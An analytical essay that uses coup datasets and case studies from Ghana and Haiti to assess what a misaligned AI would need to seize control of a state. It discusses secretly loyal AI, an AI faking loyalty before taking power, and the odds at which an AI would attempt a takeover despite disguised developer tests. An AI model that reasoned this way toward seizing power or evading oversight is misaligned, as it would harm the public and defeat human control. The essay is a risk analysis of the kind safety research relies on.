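# What coups show about the resources an AI would need to seize a state

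## What a coup is and why it is compared with an AI takeover

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of executive power by people who already belong to the state, most often army officers. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which roughly half succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12.

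People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have lately turned to the history of coups. Some of them fear an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains control of one or more states against the wishes of the people who built it. This has never happened, so there is no direct record of what it would require. Coups are the closest precedent. In a coup, a small group that is far weaker on paper than the state it belongs to tries to seize control of that state, and historians can see afterwards what resources the group had and lacked. An AI would have to obtain the same resources, find substitutes for them, or do without.

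### What counts as a coup

The political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They started from 14 earlier lists of coups, whose compilers disagreed a good deal about who can stage one and how.

To count as a coup, an attempt must target the chief executive. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed, so this was not a coup. The attempt must also be illegal. In 2008 a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down, but the law allowed this pressure, so it does not count either. Finally, the attempt must be overt, meaning that somebody visibly moved to take power. This excludes rumours and foiled plots, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. There is no minimum number of deaths,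 since most coups are bloodless.

Several earlier scholars counted only coup attempts by armed forces. Powell and Thyne also included attempts by civilian members of the government, because civilians often start a coup alone and the military decides later whether it succeeds. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia made such an attempt and failed because he lacked army support. Counting only attempts by soldiers would leave out failures like his and make coups look easier than they are.

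Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary. By that rule the 1991 Soviet attempt failed, because its leaders deposed Gorbachev for only three days. An older test was whether the conspirators had installed a government of their own choosing, but applying it requires knowing what they wanted, and coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy. The seven-day rule is easier to check, but holding power for a week is far short of governing a country.

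Older lists mixed coups with several other kinds of upheaval, which Powell and Thyne removed.

| Event | Example | Why it is not a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution or popular protest | South Korea, 1960: student riots lead to President Rhee's resignation | Nobody inside the government tried to seize power |
| Civil war or insurgency | El Salvador, 1981: the FMLN rebels launch their first major offensive | No part of the government aided the rebels |
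| Assassination from outside | Rwanda, 1994: the killing of President Habyarimana | On Powell and Thyne's reading, the killers came from outside the government |
| Foreign invasion | Uganda, 1979: the Tanzanian army drives out Idi Amin | Foreigners were the main actors |
| Self-coup | Syria, 1962: Premier Khaled el-Azm dissolves parliament and rules by decree | The leader already held office |

Whether an event counts as a coup depends more on who carries it out than on how they do it. The killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 was part of a coup because the killers belonged to a conspiracy within the state. The 1953 overthrow in Iran also counts, despite the CIA's involvement, because Iranians carried it out.

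The 14 lists held 2,141 candidate events, which Powell and Thyne reduced to 1,259 by merging incomplete records with fuller ones. They could confirm 450 of these, and they added seven cases of their own. These rules excluded many events, including 52 self-coups, which writers on AI often count as coups.

A takeover by an AI would not strictly be a coup, because an AI is not a member of the state's elite, even if a ministry depends on it. The Tanzanian invasion was not a coup either. But the list of things that plotters need still applies to an AI.

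### Plotters, helpers and a misaligned AI

Four groups matter in any coup. In an invented example, a colonel and three fellow officers agree to remove their president. These four are the plotters, who know the plan and share its aim before the coup starts. That night they send 300 soldiers to the palace, telling them to expect a riot. The 300 are the rebel troops, who take part in the coup whether or not they know its aim. The palace guard fights back, and the interior minister resists by telephone. They are the loyalists. Another 20,000 soldiers wait for news in barracks across the country. They are bystander units, armed but committed to neither side when the coup begins. If they all stay in barracks, the colonel may well win.

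So four people shared the aim, and 304 took part. Deception supplied most of the hands.

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual argument for worrying about one. More power, more resources and a better ability to survive would raise an AI's chance of reaching almost any goal. If its values match its programmers' poorly, it could pursue goals that no human wants. The argument does not depend on the AI being conscious. The size of the danger is still uncertain. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

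An AI seeking power could get help from two kinds of people. A human co-conspirator knowingly helps it take power, as the colonel's three friends helped him. An unwitting helper does a task without knowing its purpose, whether deceived or paid to do it, like the soldiers who thought they were guarding against a riot. Past coups offer plenty of evidence about what both kinds of people can contribute, but none about an attempt with no human plotter, because every coup has had at least one.

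### Past coups as a reference class

Forecasters often estimate how a new kind of event will go by looking at a reference class of similar past cases. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does something like this with a single case, using Chile's coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. In that coup, the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The parallel is that both events happen quickly, with few warning signs, and are hard to reverse. The paper notes that humans carried out the whole of the Chilean coup, but suggests that a sufficiently autonomous AI might one day orchestrate something similar through remote coordination.

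The coup in Chile shows that an established order can fall quickly, but a single successful case can't establish which resources the plotters needed. To find that out, we have to compare several hundred coup attempts, including failures, and check for each resource whether the plotters who lacked it lost. The overall success rate of these attempts is a poor guide to an AI's chances, because the people who made them already had rank, colleagues and often troops. It is more useful to work out how many people had to know, who had to obey and which forces had to stay out, and then ask how a misaligned AI would meet each requirement.

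The data exclude by definition any plot that police broke up before it was carried out, so they understate how often secrecy fails. Powell and Thyne also relied heavily on Western newspapers, and *The New York Times* supplied 77% of their citations. To check for bias, they tested whether the events they could not confirm clustered by region or year. They found no statistically significant pattern, though the regions that Western media cover least had the highest rates of unconfirmed events.

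A larger problem with the comparison is that coups are rare in stable democracies such as the United States, which currently leads in AI. Overthrowing the US government may take much more than overthrowing one in a country where officers have done it twice in living memory. If so, some requirements would be harder for an AI to meet than past coups suggest, though the difference hardly matters for others, such as keeping the plan hidden.

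### Whether rulers and plotters will still need other people

The most developed version of the comparison is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others. They need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy. Any of these people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell somebody about it, so power is spread among them whether or not a constitution divides it.

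Their second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of all these supporters. If it could, and if it obeyed one person, that person would no longer need to win anyone over. They call this an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of power by people who use AI in place of human supporters. It might need only a very small group, or a single person.

They see three ways this could happen. An institution's leader might openly make its AI workforce loyal only to himself. Someone, most plausibly the head of an AI company, might build AI systems that are secretly loyal to him, pass every test and later act on his behalf. Or a few people might keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill in strategy, weapons design or hacking against everyone else.

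The AI they have in mind surpasses top human experts in these fields, which they said in April 2025 was far beyond what existed. As part of their argument, they estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The estimate depends heavily on that condition. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker, but a large workforce of copies is still not an army.

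Other writers have reached much the same premise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI obedient to the dictator would make those supporters dispensable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the point to ordinary states, which have depended on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and where the threat of an uprising or a coup has restrained the worst abuses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts traditional coups, which involve many human conspirators, with one that a small group carries out using highly advanced AI. This agreement adds only limited support for the premise, because the arguments are theoretical and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the Forethought authors on the subject. Coup data can test only the historical half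 of the premise, that plotters have needed many people.

The other half of the argument is weakest on deployment. Somebody has to put the AI into the army or the ministry before it can replace anyone there, and that takes the consent of people who may see the danger. Davidson and his co-authors accept that the first two of their three dangers depend on AI being in place in key institutions. They think competition between militaries could rush it in, and that a coup would not need the whole force, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when others stayed out. Still, on this account AI may move the need for cooperation earlier more than it removes it, from soldiers obeying on the night of the coup to officials approving the machines some years before.

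Exclusive access requires less of this, and it has begun to look less hypothetical. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post written after Anthropic developed its Claude Mythos model, criticises the company's Glasswing programme for leaving one private firm to decide which infrastructure deserves protection and whom to trust with potentially harmful capabilities. The post also grants that Anthropic is by all accounts behaving responsibly. Glasswing is evidence that access can become concentrated, though nobody has used that access to seize anything.

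Power can also change hands gradually. In a December 2025 conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar warned that gradual concentration of power in a small elite could be as dangerous as a deliberate grab. We can learn much less from past coups about this gradual process than about a sudden seizure.

### From an AI-enabled coup to a takeover by the AI

An AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover could look alike to onlookers. In both, machines do the work that soldiers and officials once did, but they end up serving human plotters in a coup and an AI in a takeover.

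Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the danger of a small group using AI to stage a coup exists whether or not anyone learns to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals people set for it. If alignment works, the group can align the AI to itself. If alignment fails and nobody notices, the group may stage its coup with an AI that only pretends to be loyal, and the coup might succeed until the AI seized power for itself. Only an obviously misaligned AI would deter plotters.

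In a 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described a president who gives a robot army to an AI he believes is loyal. The president's coup succeeds, but in carrying it out he unwittingly lays the groundwork for the AI to take over.

The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that this ought to deter plotters, because a company that gave an AI a secret loyalty would have proof that an AI can hide its goals, and should wonder whether its AI was fooling it too. Davidson doubted this, since the AI might pass outsiders' tests only because the company had trained it to, and still be unable to fool the company's own, better tests. He granted that a company already worried about misalignment would hesitate to push its systems into the military, and that this would help.

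He also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before an AI could scheme unaided. A company can put a large research effort into teaching a system to pass particular tests, whereas an AI acting on its own has to work out its situation and get past tests it has never seen. This seems right, and human help is the main difference between the two scenarios. A human plotter also gives the AI an office, legal authority over buildings and budgets, and a face that other officials recognise. Without the plotter, the AI has to get each of these elsewhere or manage without it.

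For any one requirement of a coup, then, there are three possible verdicts:

- A misaligned AI could meet it alone.
- It could meet it only through people or machines that it must first win over or control.
- It could not meet it.

The middle verdict covers everything from paying a stranger for an errand to gaining control of an army's drones, and how difficult that earlier step is usually decides the matter. Verdicts can also change. If a country replaces soldiers with autonomous machines, an AI may gain abilities it lacked before by controlling the machines.

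## How often coups succeed and what the success rate measures

About half of the coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, though the figure depends on which events are counted. This rate describes past coups fairly well, but it is a much weaker forecast for an AI. Past plotters already had rank and troops, and most of them seem to have acted only when their chances looked good.

### Four lists of coups

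Researchers mostly use four worldwide lists of coups. Powell and Thyne keep theirs up to date. The version that Qi (2024) downloaded for *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* ran to 2023 and included 491 attempts, of which 245 had succeeded. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt made in Niger that day, and they have announced substantial revisions to the whole list.

The largest list is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, which also records conspiracies that never reached an attempt. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus list, which adds who the plotters were, what they wanted and their relationship to the ruling regime. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) describes a fourth list, which the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coups d'Etat 1946-2021* extends to 2021.

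| List | Years | What it includes | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, as first published | 1950–2010 | Illegal, overt attempts by state elites; success means seven days in power | 457 attempts, 227 successful |
| Powell and Thyne, as Qi used it | 1950–2023 | The same | 491 attempts, 245 successful |
| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 | 1945 to early 2026 | Coups, failed attempts and conspiracies, including self-coups | 472 realised, 408 attempted, 281 conspiracies |
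| Colpus, by Chin and colleagues | Since the Second World War | Coups sorted by whether the plotters wanted a new leader or a new regime | 47 events that the Cline Center had lacked |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1946–2021 | Forceful seizures by elite factions in countries of over 500,000 people; success means one month in power | 434 in an earlier edition for 1960–2006 |

The rules for what counts as success affect borderline cases. Powell and Thyne would count a junta that holds the capital for two weeks as a success, while Marshall and Marshall would count it as a failure. The Cline Center's inclusion of self-coups probably affects the success rate more, because leaders who already hold office succeed much more often than outsiders. Qi's doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), counted 110 attempts by incumbents between 1945 and 2024 to stay in office past the end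 of their mandate, of which 87 (79%) succeeded.

The lists also share sources and cases, so their agreement on a rate near one half is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Powell and Thyne used an early edition of the Marshalls' list as one of their 14 sources. The Marshalls, who had worked mainly from the news digest *Keesing's Record of World Events*, later checked their list against Powell and Thyne's and added some cases. The Cline Center began with several of the same older compilations and then added Powell and Thyne's events. In 2025 it reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them. In 2026 it added 47 more from Colpus.

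### Counting the plots that never launched

The Cline Center counts 880 launched coups, of which 472 (54%) succeeded. Including the 281 known conspiracies lowers the success rate to 41% (472 of 1,161). The lower figure is closer to what a would-be plotter faces at the outset, because a plot that the police break up before launch has also failed.

Both figures depend on which events are counted. Some of the 281 conspiracies may be governments' inventions, and removing these would raise the success rate. Powell and Thyne excluded 167 candidate events because they involved no open move to take power. One was an alleged plot in Haiti in October 2000, when the government arrested eight senior police officers. It is unclear whether the officers would have acted.

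Counting plots that left no record, however, would lower the success rate. These include coups that officers discussed and then decided against. If there were as many of these plots as there are recorded conspiracies, the rate would be 33%, but nobody knows the true number. The Marshalls are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, but they describe their coverage of failed attempts as good and their coverage of plots as questionable.

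When the Cline Center searched the past more thoroughly for coups, it mostly found failed attempts and conspiracies. Version 2.1.3 of its dataset, which ran to 2023, held 443 realised coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. Two yearly updates have since added a net 161 events, of which only 29 were successes. Some of the additions are new coups, but most came from the more thorough search. The updates lowered the success rate for launched coups from 56% to 54%, and the rate for all events, including conspiracies, from 44% to 41%.

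### Where and when plotters try

Coups are much rarer than they used to be. Qi's tally of Powell and Thyne's data shows a peak of 18 attempts in 1966. From 1950 to 2010 there were about 7.5 attempts a year. The updated list adds 34 for the next thirteen years, or 2.6 a year, assuming Powell and Thyne did not change the older entries. In an interview in TRANSCEND's *Map*, Powell attributed the decline largely to the end of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union no longer had the same reasons to sponsor coups, and to changes in the world economy.

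The decline has not been steady. allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted* lists Burkina Faso, Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Sudan, along with Madagascar in 2025, among the countries where soldiers have taken power since 2020.

The success rate has changed much less than the number of attempts. It dipped towards the end of the twentieth century, and then 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. Powell and Thyne took this 67% success rate as a sign that plotters were doing better, but the jump could easily be luck, since a fair coin tossed 18 times gives 12 or more heads about 12% of the time. Of the 34 attempts that Powell and Thyne have added for later years, 18 succeeded (53%).

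Success rates also differ only modestly between most regions. In Powell and Thyne's original data, 56% of attempts succeeded in Asia, 52% in Africa, 48% in the Americas and 46% in the Middle East. The rate in Europe was lower, at 33%, but that is based on only twelve attempts, four of which succeeded.

The contrast between attempts and successes is sharpest across types of regime. Qi sorted the 491 attempts by the type of government in power at the time and also counted country-years (one country observed for one year). The attempt rates here are the number of attempts divided by the number of country-years.

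| Government in power | Attempts | Country-years | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 110 | 638 | 17.2 | 48.2% |
| Personalist (one dominant leader) | 113 | 1,477 | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Dominant party | 82 | 2,569 | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Monarchy | 25 | 1,056 | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Democracy | 122 | 5,303 | 2.3 | 51.6% |
| Other | 39 | 322 | 12.1 | 53.8% |

Plotters tried more than seven times as often under military governments as under democracies, yet they won at nearly the same rate.

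Income matters mainly for how often people attempt coups. The economist Paul Collier attributes Africa's large share of coups to poverty, low growth and the political violence that goes with them. Powell points out that poorer West Africa has had many coups and the richer south of the continent very few. Chin and colleagues find that poverty predicts coups that aim to change the whole regime, but not those that only replace one leader with another. However, *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a study by London School of Economics students covering 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, found that poverty was a weak predictor on its own. In its tests, the armed forces' influence over government mattered more than six times as much as the next most important variable.

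Evidence about rich democracies is thin. Qi counts 122 attempts against democracies, but that category includes every presidential or parliamentary government, however poor or new. The LSE students put over 90% of coups under non-democracies, partly because they class countries that hold rigged elections as a separate, hybrid type. The twelve European attempts are the closest thing to a sample from rich countries, but they are so few that the underlying success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. The Cline Center lists the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and a self-coup. The LSE students' models missed that event and the storming of government buildings in Brazil two years later.

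There is no usual success rate for estimating an AI's chances of seizing control of the United States, because there have been too few coup attempts in countries like it. That rarity is itself informative, since officers in those countries may have judged their chances too poor to try.

### Why the rate sits near one half

Plotters can do the sum themselves. Let V be what they gain by winning, C what they lose by failing, and p their chance of success, with both gain and loss measured against staying quiet. On average an attempt is worth pV − (1 − p)C. That is positive, and the attempt worth making, once

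p > C / (V + C).

Plotters who value victory as much as they fear defeat should attempt a coup if they think it has at least a 50% chance of success. The threshold falls to 25% if victory matters three times as much to them as defeat, and rises to 75% if defeat matters three times as much as victory.

Qi sets V equal to C because nobody can measure the worth of ruling a country or of one's own life, and concludes that plotters need at least an even chance of success to attempt a coup. The observed success rate is 49.9%, slightly below that. Qi explains the shortfall by saying that the rate is an average, and that some plotters act irrationally or out of fear for their own safety. The observed rate is weak support for setting V equal to C, because plotters willing to act on a 30% chance could also succeed about half the time if their actual chances were usually better than that minimum.

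Capozza's working paper *When Coups Win* (2026) gives a stronger account of why the average should fall at the threshold itself. In it, a core of plotters moves as soon as its prospects justify the risk of execution. A colonel who needs a 50% chance of success, and whose chances rise gradually as he wins over other officers, will launch at just over 50%. If a hundred colonels like him launched coups, about fifty would succeed, whichever governments they faced. Under a strong government, most such colonels would never reach 50% and so would never launch. Capozza therefore argues that the success rate measures the plotters' own ratio of risk to reward and is not evidence about the regimes they attack, and that this is why the rate barely changes as attempts become rare.

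The figures above fit this well. Attempts vary sevenfold across regimes and have fallen by about two-thirds since 2010, while the success rate stays close to one half. Some countries fit less well. In Qi's table, Venezuela had 13 attempts and no successes, which would happen about once in 8,000 times if each attempt had an even chance. Plotters succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts in Argentina and 9 of 13 in Haiti. Perhaps Venezuelan officers had less to fear from failure, or were bad at judging their chances. Neither explanation fits a single threshold of one half.

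Self-coups are a bigger problem for treating the success rate as the threshold. Qi notes that leaders who fail to extend their own rule usually suffer less than officers who fail to overthrow them. With a lower C, these leaders should accept worse odds, so if the success rate equalled the threshold, self-coups would succeed less often than ordinary coups. Instead, they succeed 79% of the time, against about 50% for ordinary coups. This is probably because a sitting leader often starts far above the threshold, with the ministries and the police already answering to him. So the success rate tracks the threshold only when plotters start out weak and gain ground slowly. If a president's trip abroad suddenly raises a colonel's chances from 30% to 80%, he launches at 80%, and his success is weak evidence of the lowest odds he would have accepted.

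Plotters also have to estimate p, their chance of success. Those who overrate it launch more often than those who underrate it, so the people who act are on average too optimistic. A group that requires a 60% chance, and believes it has one, may really have 45%. So an observed success rate of one half is compatible with plotters who meant to act only at considerably better odds.

### Testing for selection

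A steady success rate could also mean that coups have roughly even odds of success wherever they happen, and that plotters don't pick their moments at all. Qi tried to distinguish between the two explanations using a two-stage statistical model, a probit model with sample selection.

The first stage uses every country-year and estimates the probability of a coup attempt, given the type of regime, income per head, recent growth, political violence and the country's history of coups. The second stage uses only the country-years with an attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeds. Each stage leaves something unexplained, such as the effect of a quarrel inside the palace guard that the plotters knew about but no dataset records. The model also estimates the correlation between the two unexplained parts, called rho, which runs from −1 to 1. Rho should be positive if plotters use private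 knowledge to choose good moments, because the hidden factors that prompt an attempt should also help it succeed, and near zero if they launch at random.

Qi's estimates of rho are all positive, but they are unstable. In the paper of May 2024, rho was 0.709 and not statistically significant (p = 0.445). In the thesis that September, it was 0.898 and significant at the 1% level when the model used the number of previous coups. When Qi replaced that number with the time since the last coup, rho fell to 0.386 and was significant only at the 10% level. The estimated effect of previous coups also reversed between the two works, from slightly deterring coups to encouraging them.

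A deeper weakness is that the paper separates the two stages largely by assuming that past coups affect whether plotters try but not whether they win. That is hard to believe of a country like Bolivia, where officers had 23 recorded attempts to learn from. It seems like common sense to me that plotters choose their moments, but these estimates do little to show how selective they are.

The results on regime type are more robust. In the thesis, a coup attempt in a given year was 7 percentage points more likely under a military regime than under a dominant party, and 2.4 points more likely under a personalist ruler than under a dominant party. The model also gives military regimes a higher chance of a successful coup than dominant-party regimes, although a smaller share of attempts against them succeeded (48% against 54%). Selection would produce this reversal if officers under a junta act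 on moderate odds while those under a disciplined party wait for an exceptional opening. Plotters against juntas would then succeed less often per attempt even though juntas are easier to topple.

The same effect can hide the value of almost any resource. Suppose that controlling a tank regiment adds 30 percentage points to a plot's chance of success, and that all plotters launch once their chance reaches 50%. Plotters with tanks will launch when everything else gives them a 20% chance, while plotters without tanks will wait until everything else gives them 50%. Both groups then succeed about half the time, and a researcher who compared only their success rates would conclude that tanks are useless. The value of the tanks would show up in how often each group attempted a coup.

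Capozza's most surprising claim is that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower. People with few guns may win often because they wait for better odds, perhaps because failure is worse for them. Their success rate therefore doesn't show that an AI without guns would do well too. When plotters succeeded without a particular resource, we have to ask what they had instead.

### How an AI's threshold would differ

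A misaligned AI that weighed its chances the same way would have a different V, a different C and different information. It might not act on expected values at all, but the formula at least shows the direction of each difference's effect.

An AI with an open-ended goal that more power would always serve could value control of a state far more than a colonel values a presidency. If V, the gain from success, is nine times C, the loss from failure, the threshold chance of success is 10%. An AI with modest aims that people already let it pursue would gain little by seizing power, so its threshold would be high.

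The loss from failure, C, is harder to judge. A colonel who fails risks prison, exile or death, and sometimes his family suffers too. An AI risks shutdown or retraining, which may matter to it only because it could no longer pursue its goal. If other copies carried on after one failed, C would be smaller still and the threshold lower. But developers who caught one copy might withdraw all of them. The AI would then lose any later, better opportunities, which could make C very large.

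Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Obote was trying to remove him from his command. If D is the loss that a plotter expects from staying quiet, the threshold falls to (C − D) / (V + C). If V equals C and D is half of C, an attempt is worth making at a 25% chance of success instead of 50%. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would be in Amin's position. An AI that expected to be more capable next year, with access to more of the government's systems, would have a reason to wait, and its threshold would rise.

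Human plotters also have to satisfy more than one person's threshold, meaning the minimum chance of success each will accept. The colonel may be content with 40%, but if the commander of the armoured brigade wants 70%, the plotters must wait until the odds reach 70% or go ahead without the tanks. An AI working without human co-conspirators has only its own threshold to meet, which lowers the chance of success at which an attempt would go ahead. If it needs a willing general, it has to meet his threshold too.

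An AI that handled a defence ministry's messages might know better than any colonel which officers were wavering. It would then make fewer hopeless attempts, and a larger share of its attempts would succeed, even though the threshold for success would be the same. But an AI's attempt would have no precedent, and it could badly misjudge how people would respond.

An AI would face an uncertainty that colonels rarely do, because developers can stage fake opportunities to see what it will do. Suppose that a fraction t of its apparent opportunities are tests, and that acting in a test is as bad for the AI as a failed attempt. If V is the gain from success and C the loss from failure, the chance of success it needs in a real opportunity rises to C / ((V + C)(1 − t)). If one opportunity in five is a test, an AI that would otherwise act at a 50% chance of success needs 62.5%. Tests that the AI can't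 tell from real opportunities therefore deter it from acting as well as reveal whether it would, provided that it believes they are common.

Most of these differences could go either way, so there is no good reason to assume that an AI takeover would have the same even odds as a coup. An AI willing to try at low odds would be dangerous even if most of its attempts failed. If it lost little by failing, it might try with a 10% chance of success, and ten independent attempts would give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because defenders would learn from the failures they noticed.

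## How many people a coup takes and how plots stay secret

Plotters can improve their odds by bringing more officers into the plan, but every officer they approach might report them. So they usually tell very few people and give orders to the rest. The number of rebel troops can therefore be hundreds of times the number of plotters.

### What the records hold

None of the main lists of coups appears to count the soldiers who took part. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, which re-examines Powell and Thyne's cases, records whether a coup's leaders were junior officers, relatives of the ruler or members of his ethnic group. Its coding rules do not cover the size of the force they led.

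Under those rules, a coup attempt needs at least one serving member of the military or security forces, and either a movement of troops or weapons or a public announcement that the ruler has gone. A single officer who made such an announcement would qualify.

Figures for how many people took part have to come from histories of individual coups, and the winners often supply them. Plotters are harder to count than troops, because plotters don't keep membership lists and many people claim after a victory to have been involved from the start.

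Two failed attempts in Haiti give some idea of the range. In April 1989, according to the same appendix, four officers organised the kidnapping of the military ruler, General Prosper Avril. Their soldiers seized him as he came home from a party before dawn and drove him to the airport to deport him, but his presidential guard rescued him there. The attempt collapsed when the rebels offered the presidency to another general and he turned it down. Perhaps they had kept the plot so small that they had not asked him beforehand.

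In April 1970 Colonel Octave Cayard took the coast guard's three working ships, with 118 crew, and shelled the presidential palace in Port-au-Prince over two days. When no wider rebellion followed, he sailed to the American base at Guantánamo Bay. A 1977 American assessment put Haiti's army, navy and air corps at about 6,400 men, so Cayard had under 2% of the regular forces, not counting the president's private militia.

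### Ghana, February 1966

President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana left Accra for Peking and Hanoi on 21 February 1966, and his army overthrew him three days later. *Initial Measures of New Regime* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1966) quotes the new head of government, General Joseph Ankrah, as saying that a coup had long been in mind but was decided on only three weeks beforehand, in Kumasi. Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka, who led the military action, commanded the army's 2nd Brigade there.

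The new ruling council had seven members, four soldiers and three policemen. Its membership is the closest thing to a list of the plot's inner circle, though it shows who got office afterwards. The members included Kotoka, Major A. A. Afrifa, police commissioner John Harley, and Colonel Albert Ocran, who commanded the other brigade. If Harley knew of the plot in advance, the head of a service that should have detected it was already on the plotters' side.

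Afrifa later described the operation in a book, which The Legon Observer (1967), a Ghanaian fortnightly, quoted. At 4 a.m. on 23 February, 600 men set off south from Tamale, in northern Ghana, officially on a test exercise with an unknown destination. The plan was for the exercise to become a real operation at 4 a.m. the next day, and the columns then made for the radio station, the president's fortified residence at Flagstaff House, and Osu Castle.

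Moving 600 soldiers for a whole day would normally have raised suspicion, but the army had been on standby since November 1965 to go to Rhodesia, where a white minority government had just declared independence. Afrifa wrote that the plotters used the standby to deceive the intelligence service. It gave them an innocent explanation, which people already believed, for soldiers being on the road at odd hours.

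The 600 were only part of the force. Ocran said that two brigades totalling 3,000 men carried out the coup, which fits with the fact that units occupied key points in Accra and the other main towns. About 200 presidential guards defended Flagstaff House. Many surrendered by 11 a.m., but others held out until the next day. Ocran said that no more than 27 people died.

Afrifa's book also explains how a few officers could gain control of so many men. His job included watching exercises and reporting on them to his brigade commander. This took him to Elmina, on the coast, where a battalion of about a thousand men was on exercise. He told the battalion's commander about his plan for a coup and persuaded him to turn the exercise into an operation. The plotters could gain the whole battalion by telling one more person, but that person might have refused and reported Afrifa.

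### Ghana, April 1967

Fourteen months later, some junior officers tried the same method against the men who had first used it. In the early hours of 17 April 1967, a detachment of the reconnaissance squadron drove to Accra from Ho, in the east. Its size is usually put at about 120 men, though this figure is less well documented than those for 1966. Lieutenant S. B. Arthur led the detachment, and according to EAUMF's *NLC member Lt. Gen. Emmanuel Kotoka killed in coup attempt*, the operation was code-named "Guitar-boy".

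The Legon Observer's correspondent went over the road map afterwards and could not find a route that avoided notice. The troops had to cross one of two bridges, and the army had kept one of them under heavy guard for about a year. After the bridge, every road ran past police posts or army camps, and the armoured vehicles must have been slow. Ankrah said the officers had taken advantage of "operational movements". The police knew about the exercise and so saw no need to report it, he said, and in any case one has to trust officers. The correspondent thought this was no answer, because somebody should have noticed that the troops had gone beyond the limits of their exercise.

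The rebels took the radio station, and Arthur announced that he had taken over the country. Another lieutenant, Moses Yeboah, led the men who captured and killed Kotoka, by then a general and head of the armed forces. Kotoka usually had only one guard, who was not always armed. The radio broadcast news of the coup at 6 a.m., but by 10 a.m. a captain from the rebels' own reconnaissance squadron was announcing that it had failed. A military tribunal later had Arthur and Yeboah executed.

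Ankrah claimed that the rebels had planned to murder every officer ranked lieutenant-colonel or above. His government had just defeated them, so the claim needs some caution. If it was true, the rebels could hardly have asked any senior officer for help.

### What the comparison shows about numbers

The table compares the three best-documented forces. The Haitian share uses the 1977 figure. The Ghanaian shares assume an army of 10,000 men, a round number chosen to give a sense of scale. A larger army would make these shares smaller.

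| Attempt | Known leaders | Rebel troops | Share of the regular forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, February 1966 | Two brigade commanders and a major, with senior police on the later council | 600 from Tamale, 3,000 in all by Ocran's count | About 6%, or 30% in all | Won in about a day |
| Ghana, April 1967 | Two lieutenants | About 120 | About 1% | Lost within hours |
| Haiti, April 1970 | A colonel | 118 | Under 2% | Lost after two days |

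The 1967 attempt failed because nobody else joined the plotters and their broadcast convinced too few people that they had already won. About 120 men were enough to cross the country, take the radio station and kill the head of the armed forces, so the attempt does not really show that 1% is too few and 6% is enough. Against a prepared defender, though, 120 men might not have got that far. Even in 1966, when 600 men would have outnumbered the guards at Flagstaff House by three to one, the fighting there lasted into a second day.

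The number of men a plotter can bring also depends on his rank. Kotoka and Ocran had 3,000 men because they commanded brigades, while a lieutenant commands a few dozen. The 1966 plotters had other advantages, including an absent president and crowds who celebrated his fall. With two cases and this many differences, it's impossible to say how Arthur would have done with 600 men, and he would have had to be a different sort of officer to bring that many.

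Both plots stayed hidden until troops were in the capital, and both depended on an authorised exercise to get them there, so secrecy fairly clearly did not decide which one succeeded. Arthur's circle was small enough to keep its secret, but it included nobody who could bring in another battalion. Anyone who could have done so could also have had him arrested.

### A model of the secrecy problem

Suppose that each plotter independently has a 2% chance of exposing the plan before the coup, whether by informing, talking or behaving oddly. A plan known to n people then stays secret with probability 0.98ⁿ. The 2% is an invented figure, used to illustrate how quickly the risk of exposure grows with the number of plotters.

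| People who know | Chance that the plan stays secret |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 600 | About 1 in 180,000 |

On these numbers the 1966 plotters could not have let all 600 men from Tamale into the secret, and they had no need to.

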